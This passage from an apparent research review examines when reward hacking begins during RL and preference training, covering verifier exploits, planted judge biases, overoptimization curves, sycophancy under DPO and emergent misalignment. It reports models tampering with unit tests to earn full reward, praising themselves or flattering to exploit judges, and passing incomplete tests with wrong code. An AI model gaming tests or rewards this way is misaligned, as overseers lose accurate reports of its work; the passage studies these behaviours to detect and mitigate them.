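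In *Verifier Errors in RLVR*, Moya, Thornley and Lin (2026) study exploits that earn exactly the same reward as correct answers. They consider automatic checkers that give a reward of 1 or 0, and assume that the checker accepts every correct answer and some wrong ones. Let p be the share of all answers that the checker accepts and q the share of accepted answers that are exploits. The policy's average reward is p, but the share of all answers that are correct is p(1 − q).

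Exploits and correct answers can increase together. Suppose the acceptance rate, p, rises from 40% to 60% while the exploiting share of accepted answers, q, rises from 30% to 40%. Correct answers rise from 28% to 36% of all answers, and exploits from 12% to 24%. An accuracy test would show improvement even though exploits had doubled. If p then reaches 70% and q reaches 60%, correct answers fall back to 28% and exploits reach 42%. Accuracy starts to fall when p times the rate of increase of q exceeds (1 − q) times the rate of increase of p.

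To find out when q grows, Moya and colleagues follow the log-odds of an exploit against a correct answer, z. For training by exact gradient ascent they derive

growth of z = p(1 − p) × [(s_H − s_G) · (s_G − s_N) + q × |s_H − s_G|²]

Here G stands for correct answers, H for exploits and N for rejected answers. Each s is the direction of change in the model's weights that makes that kind of answer more likely. The first term in the brackets is positive if the change that favours correct answers over rejected ones also favours exploits over correct answers. The second term is never negative, and it increases with q because exploits that already earn rewards contribute more to each update.

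If the first term is negative, exploits lose ground to correct answers while q is below some level and gain ground above it. That level changes as the model learns, so an exploit could in principle lose ground early in training and gain it later, or it could keep losing ground. In the simplest case, with one answer of each kind and a separate logit for each answer, z grows in proportion to the share of exploits minus the share of correct answers. An exploit that starts out rarer than the correct answer then falls further behind. A rare exploit that earns no more reward than a correct answer therefore needs another advantage to overtake it, such as being easier for the network to learn. Praise in the running example earns its own reward bonus, so it doesn't face this obstacle.

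In their simulations with simple policies, the outcome depended on how common exploits were at the start. When exploits made up 10% of accepted answers, accuracy improved throughout the recorded period. At 30% it improved and then declined, and at 50% it declined from the start. They also trained a language model with half a billion parameters to replace digits in a sequence. The checker tested only the last two digits, and the prompt included a hint with the right ending but a wrong beginning, so copying the hint would pass the checker with a wrong answer. After 20 rounds of GRPO, the checker accepted 99.4% of test answers, but only 2.2% were correct. Exploits already made up 30% of the demonstrations given to the model before GRPO, so the experiment shows that an exploit can take over, but not that a rare one can emerge late.

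### A known bias in the judge

The most direct measurements of onset come from Wang, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*. They built CHERRL, a training environment in which the researchers themselves put a bias into the judge. One judge scores each reply against a rubric, which gives the clean score. A second judge checks for a single feature and returns 1 or 0. The policy trains on

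proxy reward = clean score + α × feature bonus

The team trained Qwen3-4B, a 4-billion-parameter model, using GRPO with α at 0.5. They tested four biases on each of two datasets, VerInstruct for following instructions and HealthBench for medical questions, which made eight settings. The lexical bias favoured particular wording, such as "empower" on VerInstruct or a "feel free" closing on HealthBench. The tone bias favoured kind or reassuring closings, the self-praise bias favoured replies that praised themselves, and the format bias favoured a rigid three-part structure.

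A bonus of 0.5 is large because clean scores run from 0 to 1, so CHERRL cannot show what a three-point tilt in preference data would do. It is useful because the researchers know exactly what the bias is and can track the clean score separately. To check the clean judge, two of the researchers scored a sample of replies by hand, and their scores differed from the judge's by an average of 0.095.

The team defines onset using two measures. The first is the average gap between the proxy reward and the clean score over all replies at a step. The second is the share of replies with the shortcut among those whose proxy reward is at least 0.99. Onset is the first step at which both measures, averaged over five steps, reach their thresholds. The team tried twelve pairs of thresholds and used the most common onset step.

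The policy exploited the bias in six of the eight settings:

| Dataset and bias | Onset (step) | Range over twelve threshold pairs | Odds ratio, first 60 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| HealthBench, tone | 68 | 68–79 | 1.02 |
| HealthBench, lexical | 91 | 91–95 | 0.91 |
| VerInstruct, lexical | 116 | 115–161 | 1.09 |
| VerInstruct, format | 301 | 301–443 | 0.86 |
| HealthBench, self-praise | 460 | 460–466 | 0.57 |
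| VerInstruct, self-praise | 478 | 478–492 | 0.53 |

None of the six runs had reached onset by step 60, so by this definition a checkpoint from that step would have looked clean in all of them. The later exploitation was harmful. Training with the self-praise bias lowered the model's HealthBench score from 42.8 to 36.1, whereas training with the clean judge alone raised it to 47.4. The bonus was the same size in every setting, so something other than the strength of the bias must explain the sevenfold spread in onset.

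### Why the policy finds some biases sooner

Wang and colleagues define discoverability as how soon the policy finds a bias, and they measure it by the onset step. They argue that a shortcut spreads earlier if it tends to occur in good replies. To test this, they took the first 60 steps and divided the odds of the shortcut among successful replies by its odds among unsuccessful ones. If this odds ratio is above 1, the shortcut tends to occur with success, so training on the task reinforces it along with the skill. If the ratio is below 1, ordinary progress on the task discourages the shortcut.

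The table is broadly consistent with this. Both self-praise runs have low odds ratios and very late onsets. But there are only six runs, and the VerInstruct lexical run has the highest odds ratio without having the earliest onset.

The odds ratios also look too close together to explain such different onsets. Suppose half of the HealthBench replies without self-praise succeed. With an odds ratio of 0.57, 36% of the self-praising replies would succeed. If a success were worth 1 and a failure 0, self-praise would lower the average clean score by 0.14 and add a bonus of 0.5, for a net gain of 0.36. A reassuring closing, with an odds ratio near 1, would gain about 0.5. In the straight-line model, its log-odds would rise about 1.4 times as fast as those of self-praise, but its onset came almost seven times sooner.

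How common each shortcut was at the start could explain the rest, because an odds ratio does not measure that. If 5% of the untrained model's medical answers ended with reassurance and 0.01% praised themselves, the straight-line model would give about the observed ratio of onsets. These percentages are invented, but a chatbot plausibly reassures patients far more often than it praises its own answers.

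The researchers attribute the lack of exploitation in two settings, tone on VerInstruct and format on HealthBench, to the rarity of the favored behavior. A blessing is an odd way to end an instruction-following task, and a rigid three-part template suits few medical questions. The proxy reward and the clean score stayed close together in both settings. The researchers expect that much longer training would lead to exploitation, but did not test this. The two runs are equally consistent with the policy never exploiting the bias.

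### How fast exploitation grows, and the size of the bias

The team defines exploitability as how quickly the shortcut spreads after onset. In five of the six runs, its prevalence rose by at least 40% within 100 steps. The exception was the format bias on VerInstruct. The team suspected that the structure was hard for the model to produce, so they asked the untrained Qwen3-4B for each feature directly, 300 times per bias. It produced the lexical feature every time, the tone 98.7% of the time, self-praise 95% of the time and the format 66% of the time.

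At an α of 0.5, the format shortcut took 140 steps to go from 20% to 30% of replies. The lexical shortcut on HealthBench went from 20% to 60% in 18 steps, which is roughly 25 times as fast in log-odds. The format's difficulty probably contributed to its slower growth, though a model that produces the format two times in three when asked could in theory use it in far more than 30% of its replies.

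The lexical run also provides a rough check on whether log-odds rise in a straight line. Prevalence reached 20%, 40% and 60% at steps 93, 103 and 111. Log-odds therefore rose at a nearly constant rate, by 0.098 per step over the first interval and 0.101 over the second. With α at 1.0, the rate was also nearly constant, at about 0.09. With α at 0.3, it fell from 0.08 to 0.05. Three readings per run are too few to establish the shape of a curve, and none is below 20%, where the delay arises.

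Doubling the bonus from 0.5 to 1.0 did not make the shortcut spread faster once it was common, although under the simple model it would have spread twice as fast. GRPO's division by the standard deviation may explain this. When most of the differences in reward within a group come from the bonus, a larger bonus also increases the standard deviation, and the two changes cancel.

Bias size mattered more for when exploitation began. As α rose from 0.3 to 0.5 to 1.0, onset moved from step 133 to 91 to 70 for the HealthBench lexical bias, and from step 316 to 301 to 262 for the VerInstruct format bias. The largest α was more than three times the smallest, but onset came only 1.9 times sooner in the first setting and 1.2 times sooner in the second. Making a bias smaller may therefore delay exploitation by less than the simple model predicts, at least under GRPO.

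Wang and colleagues claim that shortcuts with lower odds ratios started later at every bias size, but their figures for these two settings do not support this. At an α of 0.3, the lexical bias had the lower odds ratio, 0.79 against 0.88, but started 183 steps earlier. The shortcut with the lower odds ratio also started earlier at 1.0. Only the runs at 0.5 fit the claim, and they no longer fit if the odds ratio comes from the first 30 steps instead of the first 60. The evidence that onsets vary widely is much stronger than the evidence for this explanation.

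### How far onset depends on the threshold

When prevalence follows an S-curve, it rises without a jump, so the point called "onset" depends on the threshold the researcher chooses. With a low enough threshold, a late onset would count as early.

The twelve threshold pairs in CHERRL address part of this objection. They combine reward gaps of 0.08, 0.10 and 0.12 with shortcut shares of 15%, 20%, 25% and 30%. In four of the six runs, the choice of pair moved onset by no more than 14 steps. Onset moved by 46 steps for the VerInstruct lexical bias, whose wording was already present in the background, and by 142 steps for the slow format bias. The six onset ranges don't overlap, so the runs stay in the same order under every pair. Lyu and colleagues also varied their five-point threshold between 2.5 and 10 points, and exposure remained a better predictor than the judge's acceptance rate by nearly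 the same margin.

CHERRL also reports that five of its authors labelled 120 replies from before, around and after onset without seeing the training step. Pairs of annotators agreed on 85% of the labels. This is good evidence that people can recognise the shortcuts, but the paper doesn't report whether the labels changed at the calculated onset.

All twelve pairs are fairly demanding. The reward gap is α times the share of replies in which the second judge finds the feature, so with α at 0.5, a gap of 0.08 means that at least 16% of replies already have it. A developer with a 5% threshold would flag the bias sooner. If the HealthBench lexical shortcut grew as fast below 20% as it did above, it passed 5% about 16 steps before it reached 20%. At a similar speed, the tone bias would have been above 5% by step 60, and an audit at that step could have caught it. For the format bias, extending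 the slow growth backwards gives a prevalence of about 11% before training began, so a developer using a 5% threshold might find no onset, only an increase in an already common habit.

The two self-praise runs are the least sensitive to this choice. Their onsets vary by only 6 and 14 steps across the twelve pairs and come about 400 steps after the point where all six runs would have passed CHERRL's own test.

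## When real improvement comes first and exploitation follows

Exploitation can also start late because real improvement raises the proxy score more at first. Early in training, the policy answers many prompts badly, so better answers raise both the proxy and the true objective. Later, further improvement becomes harder, and an exploit can become the easier way to raise the proxy score. An audit during the early period would measure real improvement.

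### The rise and fall of the gold score

*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022) gives the standard description of this pattern. Human ratings were too expensive for the thousands of measurements the study needed, so the researchers used a "gold" reward model with 6 billion parameters instead. They trained proxy reward models with between 3 million and 3 billion parameters on 100,000 pairs of replies labelled by the gold model. They then optimised policies against the proxies and scored the results with both the proxy and the gold model. The proxy score kept rising, while the gold score typically rose, peaked and fell.

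They measured the distance a policy had moved by d, the square root of its KL divergence from the starting policy. With a and b for two constants fitted to the data, the gain in gold score is

best-of-N: d × (a − b × d)

reinforcement learning: d × (a − b × log d)

The researchers chose the best-of-N formula after seeing results for up to 1,000 samples per prompt, and it correctly predicted results for up to 60,000. The formula for reinforcement learning fits badly near the start, where its slope is infinite.

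Setting the slope of the second formula to zero puts the peak at d = exp(a/b − 1). At x times that distance, the gold gain is x(1 − ln x) times its peak value. In their runs without a KL penalty, d grew roughly in proportion to the number of steps, so x is also a rough measure of training time:

| Training time relative to the peak | Gold gain relative to the peak |
|---|---|
| 0.25 | 60% |
| 0.5 | 85% |
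| 1 | 100% |
| 1.6 | 85% |
| 2 | 61% |
| 2.7 | about 0% |

The gold score is the same at half the peak time as at 1.6 times the peak time, so a developer cannot tell from a single measurement whether the model is still improving or already getting worse.

Random error in the proxy would not produce this fall. If the proxy equals true quality plus independent noise, both normally distributed with the same variance, then on average half of any gain in the proxy score is real, however far optimisation goes. The gold score rises more slowly than the proxy score but never falls. Gao and colleagues attribute the fall mainly to replies unlike those in the reward model's training data. If longer answers were always better in that data, the reward model may learn to reward length itself, and the policy will keep adding length after it stops improving the answers.

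A KL penalty made the gold score level off earlier on the same curve, much as stopping the run would have done, so it did not improve the trade-off. The researchers warn that this result may depend on their training settings. Policies with 1.2 billion and 6 billion parameters peaked at almost the same KL divergence, so policy size had little effect on where the peak fell.

Unlike in the running example, the labels in this experiment were correct by definition because the gold model supplied them, so all the errors came from the proxy's limited size and data. If the gold model had scored flattery highly, more flattery would have counted as improvement. Gao and colleagues say the main limitation of their work is that it leaves out the gap between labels and real human intent.

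More labels raise the best achievable gold gain, but slowly. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, repeated the experiment with a 70-billion-parameter gold model and between 600 and 300,000 comparisons. The gain grew roughly in line with √log M, where M is the number of comparisons. Going from 150,000 to 300,000 comparisons raises √log M by only about 3%. For the smallest proxy, log M fitted almost as well, so the exact formula is less certain than the slow growth. The trend also held when random noise changed a third of the labels, but this noise did not favour any particular feature.

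The initial rise isn't universal either. *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* (2025) describes best-of-N cases in which the true reward fell as soon as selection began, and others in which it stayed flat or fell before rising. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found that the same formula fits DPO. A rise followed by a fall is common but not guaranteed in both reinforcement learning and DPO.

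### The same curve after retraining the reward model

Replacing the reward model during training should delay the peak. If a developer retrains it k times on fresh feedback, and each version is as good as the last, the peak should occur k times as far from the starting policy. Gao and colleagues derived this prediction from their formula but did not test it.

Baldo, Farinhas and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Preference Reward Models with Evolving Penalties*, trained a 35-billion-parameter Qwen model for 200 steps on clinical counselling and, separately, on creative writing. They used reward models trained on human preferences, and an outside benchmark for each task served as the gold score. In both tasks, the reward model's score kept rising while the benchmark score fell from its peak. In counselling, the benchmark score fell from 3.69 at the best checkpoint to 3.37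 by step 200. In creative writing, it fell from 58.9 to 54.8.

The best checkpoint's score is partly luck, so some of the drop could be noise. But counselling scores from a different AI judge also fell, from 3.85 to 3.54. On the original judge's scores, averaged over the last 50 steps, about half of the counselling decline came from one of the benchmark's five scales, which measures whether replies sound natural. Clinical accuracy declined only slightly. The share of counselling replies that opened with "Okay" grew from almost none to about 60%, and by the end almost every story contained the word "galactic". Like the compliments in the running example, these habits do little harm in a single reply.

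Each step used 32 prompts, so 200 steps covered at most 6,400 of the 10,000 counselling conversations. The rise and fall therefore both happened within the first epoch, and a developer who waited for one full pass before auditing would have missed the good checkpoints.

The team's remedy adds penalties during training. Every five steps, a separate language model reads a sample of replies and describes a bad habit that the reward model seems to score highly. A judge then subtracts 0.5 from a reply's reward for each listed habit it shows. With this method the counselling score still declined, but by less, from a peak of 3.92 to 3.80 at the end of training.

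The team also used the list of 20 counselling habits from the penalties to repair the reward model itself. They built about 15,000 new pairs in which the preferred reply showed none of the habits and the rejected reply showed at least one, added them to the original 30,000 or so examples, and trained a new reward model. When they trained a policy against this model, the benchmark score again rose and then fell while the reward kept climbing. The policy's habits were mostly different from the old ones.

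The repair may have been weaker than it sounds. Preferred replies also had to score in the top quarter under the original reward model, so the new data may have passed on some of that model's other mistakes. Accuracy on the test set barely changed, from 78.5% to 78.6%, and the team retrained only once, in one domain. Even so, a developer who removes every known exploit from the preference data cannot assume that the next long run will stay free of exploitation.

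Rubric-based judges can produce the same curve. In *Rubric Dropout* (2026), a policy trained on medical questions reached its best gold score, 31.2%, around step 240. The gold score fell over the next 360 steps while the proxy score rose to 72%.

### Exploitation that recedes and returns

A behaviour can also be common at the start of training, fade, and come back. Wu and Tang (2026), in *From Rebound to Remedy*, trained two small models, Phi-4-mini and Llama-3.2-3B, on medium and hard programming problems. A reply earned 0.5 if the code compiled and another 3 if it passed every test. A model could earn full reward either by solving the problem or by altering the tests, which Wu and Tang made possible but never prompted.

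For roughly the first ten steps, the models tampered with the tests in many replies, but usually gained nothing because their code failed even the altered tests. Between about steps 10 and 25, they tampered less and tried to solve the problems properly, with little success. From about step 25, they tampered more again, this time successfully, and this soon became the dominant behavior. Both models went through these phases with each of five random seeds.

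After 200 steps, Phi tampered on 99.9% of test problems when it could. Without access to the tests, it solved 1.2% of the problems, compared with 15.2% for a copy trained without the ability to tamper. Llama's tampering rate was 78.9%.

Suppose a developer audits this run at steps 5 and 20. If the audit counts only successful exploits, both checkpoints pass, because most attempts fail at step 5 and attempts are rarer by step 20. If it also counts failed attempts, the developer sees that attempts were common at step 5 and had declined by step 20, and might reasonably conclude that training is removing the behavior. Requiring two clean checkpoints in a row would not help if both fell between steps 10 and 25. The low solve rate in that period looks like ordinary difficulty with hard problems.

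The delay here occurred because the models had not yet found a form of tampering that earned the reward, not because tampering was rare. They attempted it from the first step. Wu and Tang suggest that the period of honest work made the later tampering more effective by teaching the models what an acceptable answer looks like, but their experiments do not test this.

The setting is artificial, since developers can deny a model access to its tests, as acknowledged in the paper. Both models are small and date from 2024, and the phases last only a few steps. Nobody has shown a similar retreat and return for a mild bias in preference data.

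### A falling gold score before frequent exploitation

In a longer coding experiment, true performance started to fall well before exploitation became frequent. Beigi, Jin and Huang (2026), in *Proxy Reward Internalization and Mechanistic Exploitation*, trained a 14-billion-parameter coding model with an incomplete set of tests that had three known weaknesses. The proxy reward was the share of these tests that a program passed, and the gold score came from a complete set of tests.

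The proxy pass rate climbed to 0.86, while the gold pass rate rose to 0.49 near step 100 and then fell to 0.12. The researchers counted a program as an exploit if it scored at least 0.8 on the proxy and below 0.1 on the complete tests. By their criterion, sustained exploitation began around step 164, the first of two consecutive evaluations in which at least a quarter of programs were exploits. The exploit rate eventually approached 65%.

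Even an audit using the complete tests would have given no warning at step 100, when the model was the best of the entire run. A developer who had only the proxy score would have seen no warning later either.

The gap of about 64 steps between the gold peak and sustained exploitation depends partly on the strict definition of exploitation. Programs that satisfied the proxy but passed only some of the complete tests became more common before outright exploits took over. The definition excludes these programs, although many of them may have fitted the proxy at the expense of the real task. Under a broader definition, exploitation would begin earlier. The paper is mainly about internal signs that appear even before that.

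### Does a shortage of honest reward cause the switch?

In many of these runs, exploitation spreads when honest progress has stalled, but the stall may not be the cause. Exploits can also hold down the gold score by replacing correct answers. In two of the models in *Countdown-Code* (2026), cheating began when the true reward levelled off, and in two others it began as the true reward dropped, but neither pattern shows which change came first. The training curves of Gao and colleagues and of Beigi and colleagues have the same limitation, because neither team varied how easily the policy could earn reward honestly.

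Wu and Tang also trained both models on a mix of easy and medium problems. Phi kept solving these honestly and never returned to tampering, but Llama, which solved fewer of them, still did. Easier problems can differ from hard ones in more than how often they are solved, so the researchers also limited how many correct answers could contribute to each update. Each step had 256 replies, and the limit ranged from 50 correct ones down to 10. Both models returned to tampering sooner under lower limits. The paper plots these runs beside the unlimited run on easier problems, where Phi stayed honest, so the limit appears to have made Phi return to tampering when it otherwise would not have.

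This is the strongest evidence that a shortage of honest reward can cause the switch, and the relative number of rewarded examples may explain it. Tampering and solving earned the same reward, and in the simplest case of the theory by Moya and colleagues, the more common of two equally rewarded answers gains on the other. Suppose a batch contains 60 correct answers and 20 successful exploits. Without a limit, the correct answers contribute three times as many examples to the update as the exploits, but if only 10 correct answers can be rewarded, the exploits contribute twice as many. The limit also slows the model's progress at solving problems, so the experiment does not separate the effect of the immediate shortage of reward from the effect of weaker skills later.

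*Designing Effective Monitor-Based Interventions for Mitigating Reward Hacking During RL* (2026) reports similar results from another training experiment. Without monitoring, 60% of runs on easier data ended in exploitation, compared with 100% on harder data, and exploitation started later on the easier data.

Two benchmarks varied task difficulty for models that had already finished training. *Reward Hacking Benchmark* (2026) made honest solutions take more work but left the available exploits unchanged. Models that almost never used exploits on the standard tasks used them at measurable rates on the harder ones. *Hack-Verifiable Environments* (2026) used three puzzle games with five levels of difficulty and found that exploitation rose with difficulty for most models. These experiments show that a finished model exploits more when honest work is hard, but not that difficulty determines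 when a model learns to exploit during training.

The difficulty of finding a loophole can also delay exploitation by itself. *Is It Thinking or Cheating?* (2025) trained a model on the same maths task with loopholes that were easier or harder to find. With the easiest, the model reached nearly full reward within a few steps. Harder loopholes took progressively longer, but every version ended near full reward.

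A result from Beigi and colleagues fits the shortage explanation less well. At about step 180, when 40% of programs were exploits, they switched one copy of the model to the gold reward. Exploitation fell to 6% within 20 steps and later to 3%, while fully correct programs recovered towards 49%. After 80 steps, they restored the flawed proxy. Exploitation passed 25% again in 22 steps, compared with 164 in the original run. Honest reward was about as plentiful as at the earlier gold peak, yet the model returned to exploitation far sooner, presumably because it no longer had to discover the exploits. About half of its programs were still not fully correct, so a shortage of honest reward on the harder problems may have contributed.

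*BAITBENCH* (2026), a test of AI agents on machine learning tasks with planted shortcuts, provides mixed evidence for the shortage explanation. Agents took shortcuts less often when larger datasets made honest work easier, which fits the explanation. But on a task whose data contained no honest signal to learn, judges classified only 16.3% of solutions as exploits, compared with 82.5% on the task with the highest rate. The tasks had different shortcuts, so this comparison is only suggestive.

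These findings suggest that when an exploit replaces honest work, as in the coding tasks, a shortage of correct answers can make exploitation start earlier. Exploitation can still start late, because the policy must also find an exploit that works.

Preference biases often don't involve this choice. A model can answer well and flatter the user in the same reply, just as Wang and colleagues' policies could get the judge's bonus on top of the clean score. In the running example, praise adds 0.12 to the reward whether honest reward is scarce or plentiful.

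Real improvement can still affect when exploitation emerges, because GRPO divides by the standard deviation of each group's rewards. Early in training, replies differ greatly in quality, and if the standard deviation is 1, praise raises a reply's reward by 0.12 standard deviations. Once nearly all the replies are good, the standard deviation might fall to 0.25, and the same praise raises the reward by 0.48 standard deviations.

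Suppose the log-odds of praise rise by 0.4 per 100 steps until step 200 and four times as fast after that. Praise would grow from 0.1% of replies to 0.22% by step 200 and 5.2% by step 400. If the early rate continued, it would reach only 0.5% by step 400. None of the experiments above tests this prediction. If it holds, frequent honest success could speed up the spread of a small preference bias, the opposite of its effect on tampering in the coding runs.

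## What changes between the first epoch and the last on fixed data

Unlike reinforcement learning, ordinary DPO and supervised fine-tuning repeat the same examples in every epoch. If a developer audits a checkpoint after one epoch and then trains for two more, the audited model has already trained on every example, so any later change would have to come from repetition.

### What a second pass adds

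A preference pair's margin (the quantity inside σ in the DPO loss) grows as the policy learns to rank the pair correctly. The pair's weight in the next update is 1 / (1 + exp(margin)), so the weight falls from 50% at the start towards zero. On a second pass, the easily learned pairs therefore contribute little, and most of the update comes from pairs the policy still ranks wrongly or only just ranks correctly.

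*Mitigating Social Sycophancy via Pluralistic Preference Optimization* (Hatgis-Kessell, Cheng et al., 2026) reports statistics from a baseline three-epoch DPO run that trained Qwen3-8B on questions asking for personal advice. A reply counted as preferred if it took the same stance towards the user as a human reply to the same question.

| Epoch | Average margin | Average loss | Pairs ranked correctly | Average weight (at most) |
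|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.18 | 0.471 | 74.2% | 38% |
| 2 | 7.17 | 0.024 | 99.3% | 2.4% |
| 3 | 10.15 | 0.0004 | 100% | 0.04% |

The last column follows from the loss, because a pair's weight equals 1 − exp(−loss). In the second epoch, the loss was about 30 times what it would have been if every pair had the average margin, so a minority of difficult pairs must have produced most of the gradient.

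The model learned to rank every training pair correctly, but this did not carry over to new questions. Among its replies that took a clear side, 89% endorsed the user's actions, compared with 83% before training and roughly half of human replies. The model probably memorised which stance went with which question, since one person's verdict on a stranger's dilemma is hard to predict.

Memorisation could matter a great deal for a weak bias. Suppose first that the model in the running example can't memorise pairs and can only learn a general bonus for praise. As the bonus grows, the 47 pairs in every 100 that go against praise gain weight because the policy ranks them wrongly, and the two sides balance when the bonus reaches the usual 0.12. With a penalty weight of 0.1, praise then stays at 0.3% of replies even with extra epochs.

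Now let the model also adjust a separate number for each pair, which stands for memorising that pair. The 47 dissenting pairs have the larger weights, so the model memorises them faster. Once it has memorised them, it can rank them correctly without disliking praise, and they stop holding the general bonus down. The majority then pushes it higher. In this simple model, the average margins from the table would give these results:

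| Average margin | General bonus for praise | New replies that open with praise |
|---|---|---|
| 1.18 | 0.15 | 0.4% |
| 7.17 | 0.49 | 12% |
| 10.15 | 0.67 | 45% |

A bias could therefore look harmless after one epoch on fixed data and become common by the third, even with a KL penalty in the loss. The calculation only shows that this is possible. Its margins come from a run on different data, and it assumes that learning about praise and memorising a pair are separate processes, which may not be true in a real network. The drift also depends on the labels favouring one side, since memorisation would leave the bonus at zero if they were split 50–50.

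Supervised fine-tuning, in its simplest form, has no such mechanism. A model that fits the example replies well reproduces each behaviour at about the rate it occurs in them, so if 3% of the examples open with praise, about 3% of the model's replies will too. Repeated passes can make the model memorise particular answers, but opening with praise more often than the examples do would not lower the loss. Late changes in fine-tuning are therefore more likely to come from what the model infers from its examples than from a small bias in them.

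### Broad misalignment that follows the task

The best evidence for late change in fine-tuning comes from emergent misalignment, in which a model trained on a narrow task starts to behave badly on unrelated questions. In the standard example, a model trained on code with security flaws later expresses a wish to harm people. In *Overtrained, Not Misaligned*, Schreiber and Goldstein (2026) fine-tuned 12 open models with 4 to 671 billion parameters on such code, mostly with two random seeds each. They compared each model with a copy trained on secure code to control for damage that any fine-tuning might do.

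Their test had 240 unfinished sentences on subjects such as deception, violence and power. Each model completed every sentence three times, and an AI judge scored the completions from 0 to 10. Only two models, DeepSeek-V3.1 and Qwen3-235B, became significantly more misaligned than their secure-code copies with both seeds. Three others did so with one seed. For these seven runs, the researchers looked for the latest checkpoint that did not differ significantly from the secure-code copy:

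| Model | Seed | Last clean step (of 40) | Share of the task learned by then |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 100 | 8 | 93% |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 200 | 8 | 100% |
| DeepSeek-V3.1-Base | 200 | 36 | 99% |
| Qwen3-235B | 100 | 24 | 97% |
| Qwen3-235B | 200 | 12 | 75% |
| Qwen3-30B-Base | 200 | 32 | 100% |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 200 | 28 | 87% |

Misalignment appeared after the models had learned between 75% and 100% of the task, 93% on average. Stopping at the last clean checkpoint kept at least 90% of the task performance in five of the seven runs. A developer who saw that the model had learned the task, and who found nothing else wrong, would have had no reason to expect the misalignment that followed.

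"Late" here means late in learning the task, not late in training. All of this happened within one epoch of 5,400 examples, and DeepSeek-V3.1 had learned almost the whole task by step 8, a fifth of the way through. An audit at step 8 would have missed every case in the table, but one at the end of the epoch would have caught them all. The results don't cover a second epoch.

A checkpoint also counted as clean if it showed no statistically significant difference, based on 720 completions per model, so a small effect could have been present earlier. The researchers ran 23 comparisons, and one of the seven positive results is no longer significant after correcting for that number. Early stopping did not always remove the problem. Under adversarial prompts, the early-stopped Qwen3-235B behaved much like the fully trained version, although the early-stopped DeepSeek-V3.1 did no worse than its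 secure-code copy.

The order was different for other behaviours. Truthfulness fell significantly in 13 runs, and in 11 of them stopping early avoided the fall with almost no loss in task performance. In the other two, the fall began almost immediately. DeepSeek-V3.1-Base with seed 200 had become less truthful by step 3, when it had learned only 6% of the task, although its broader misalignment did not appear until after step 36, near the end of the run.

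All 12 models that Schreiber and Goldstein trained on reckless medical advice became misaligned early, at 38.6% of task progress on average, and no clean checkpoint kept 90% of the task performance. They attribute the difference to subject matter: bad medical advice overlaps with test questions about harm and safety, whereas insecure code is only distantly related to them. If this explanation is right, it counts against a long delay for most preference biases. Training pairs that favour flattery contain flattery, so they are closer to the medical advice than to the code.

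OpenAI's fine-tuning service provided no intermediate checkpoints for GPT-4o, so the researchers reduced the learning rate to 3% of its default. This removed 76.5% of the misalignment and kept 97.7% of the task performance. The result is consistent with misalignment growing as training continues beyond what the task needs, but it comes from a single setting.

### A preference method that acted in later rounds

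Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues give the clearest figures for a behaviour that barely changed in the first "epoch" of preference training but changed considerably in later ones. Their method, PlurPO, aims to stop a model automatically taking the user's side in personal conflicts. The model lists the people affected by the user's situation, writes ten candidate replies, and simulates which of those people would accept each reply. Replies that everyone accepts are then paired, as the preferred option, with replies that someone vetoes. The model trains on these pairs with a variant of DPO that also directly raises the probability of the preferred replies.

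The researchers measured how often the model endorsed the user's action, counting only replies that took a clear side. The first set of test prompts contained general requests for advice. In the second, users said they intended to do something harmful.

| | General advice | Harmful intentions |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | 0.826 | 0.523 |
| After epoch 1 | 0.834 | 0.092 |
| After epoch 2 | 0.701 | 0.041 |
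| After epoch 3 | 0.450 | 0.027 |

On general advice, an audit after the first epoch would have found no effect, but the rate fell by almost half after that. On harmful intentions, nearly all the change came in the first epoch. The base model and method were the same, so the prompts and the pairs built from them must account for the different timing.

The rates for general advice don't show how often the model took a side, which rose from about 115 in 1,000 replies before training to 151, 201 and 280 after the three epochs. Multiplying the rates by these numbers gives about 95, 126, 141 and 126 endorsements, and about 20, 25, 60 and 154 criticisms. The model endorsed users more often after the third epoch than before training, but its criticisms increased far more, from 2% of all replies to 15%. The increase in criticism looks like growth from a low base, as in the S-curve for praise, although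 the first epoch added less than a steady rise in log-odds would predict.

In each epoch, the updated model writes new candidate replies and the researchers build new pairs from them, so the data is not fixed. The delay may have occurred because the first round's replies offered few useful contrasts, or because the pairs changed as the model did. The extra term in the loss also mattered. In separate tuning runs, endorsement after training was 0.80 without the term and 0.57 with the setting the researchers chose.

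The behaviour was also one the researchers wanted. They suspect that training beyond three epochs would over-optimise the simulated approval, because the endorsement rate had fallen below the human rate of about 0.5 and was still dropping. They did not report a longer run.

PlurPO shows that a behaviour can change late in preference training, and the misalignment study shows the same for fine-tuning. Neither tested a bias that researchers had planted in preference data, so they don't show that a weak labelling bias causes such a change.

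### Damage before the first epoch ends

Other evidence suggests that even one epoch of preference training is often too long. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* trained Pythia models with 1 to 6.9 billion parameters to summarise Reddit posts, using DPO and two related methods with seven penalty weights. The researchers saved four intermediate checkpoints within a single epoch and used GPT-4 to judge how often each model's summary was better than the one in the dataset. With weak penalties, this win rate peaked after the first 25% of the data and declined for the rest of the epoch. The 1-billion-parameter model showed signs of decline almost immediately.

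These models are small and old, and a falling win rate does not show which behaviour caused it. Still, the study suggests that the end of the first epoch is an arbitrary cutoff for "early" training. An epoch on a million pairs is 100 times as long as one on 10,000. Among models of the same size, neither the training loss nor the share of correctly ranked pairs was closely related to the win rate, so these statistics did not help identify the good checkpoints.

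The form of the loss affected the decline. IPO, one of the other methods, replaces the DPO loss with a squared error that aims for a fixed margin, and it moved less far from the starting model and was less prone to over-optimisation. The simple model of memorisation above gives a possible reason. Under a squared loss with a target margin of 1, the bonus for praise settles at about 0.06 whether or not the model memorises the pairs, so further repetition does not increase it.

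The researchers also measured how well a reply's length alone could predict the policy's shift in probability towards it. Length explained more of the shift in weaker models and under stronger KL penalties. A strong penalty may therefore protect overall quality but leave the policy more dependent on a feature as simple as length, because a shallow bias may account for much of the small change the penalty allows.

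### Shortcuts in the choice of generator

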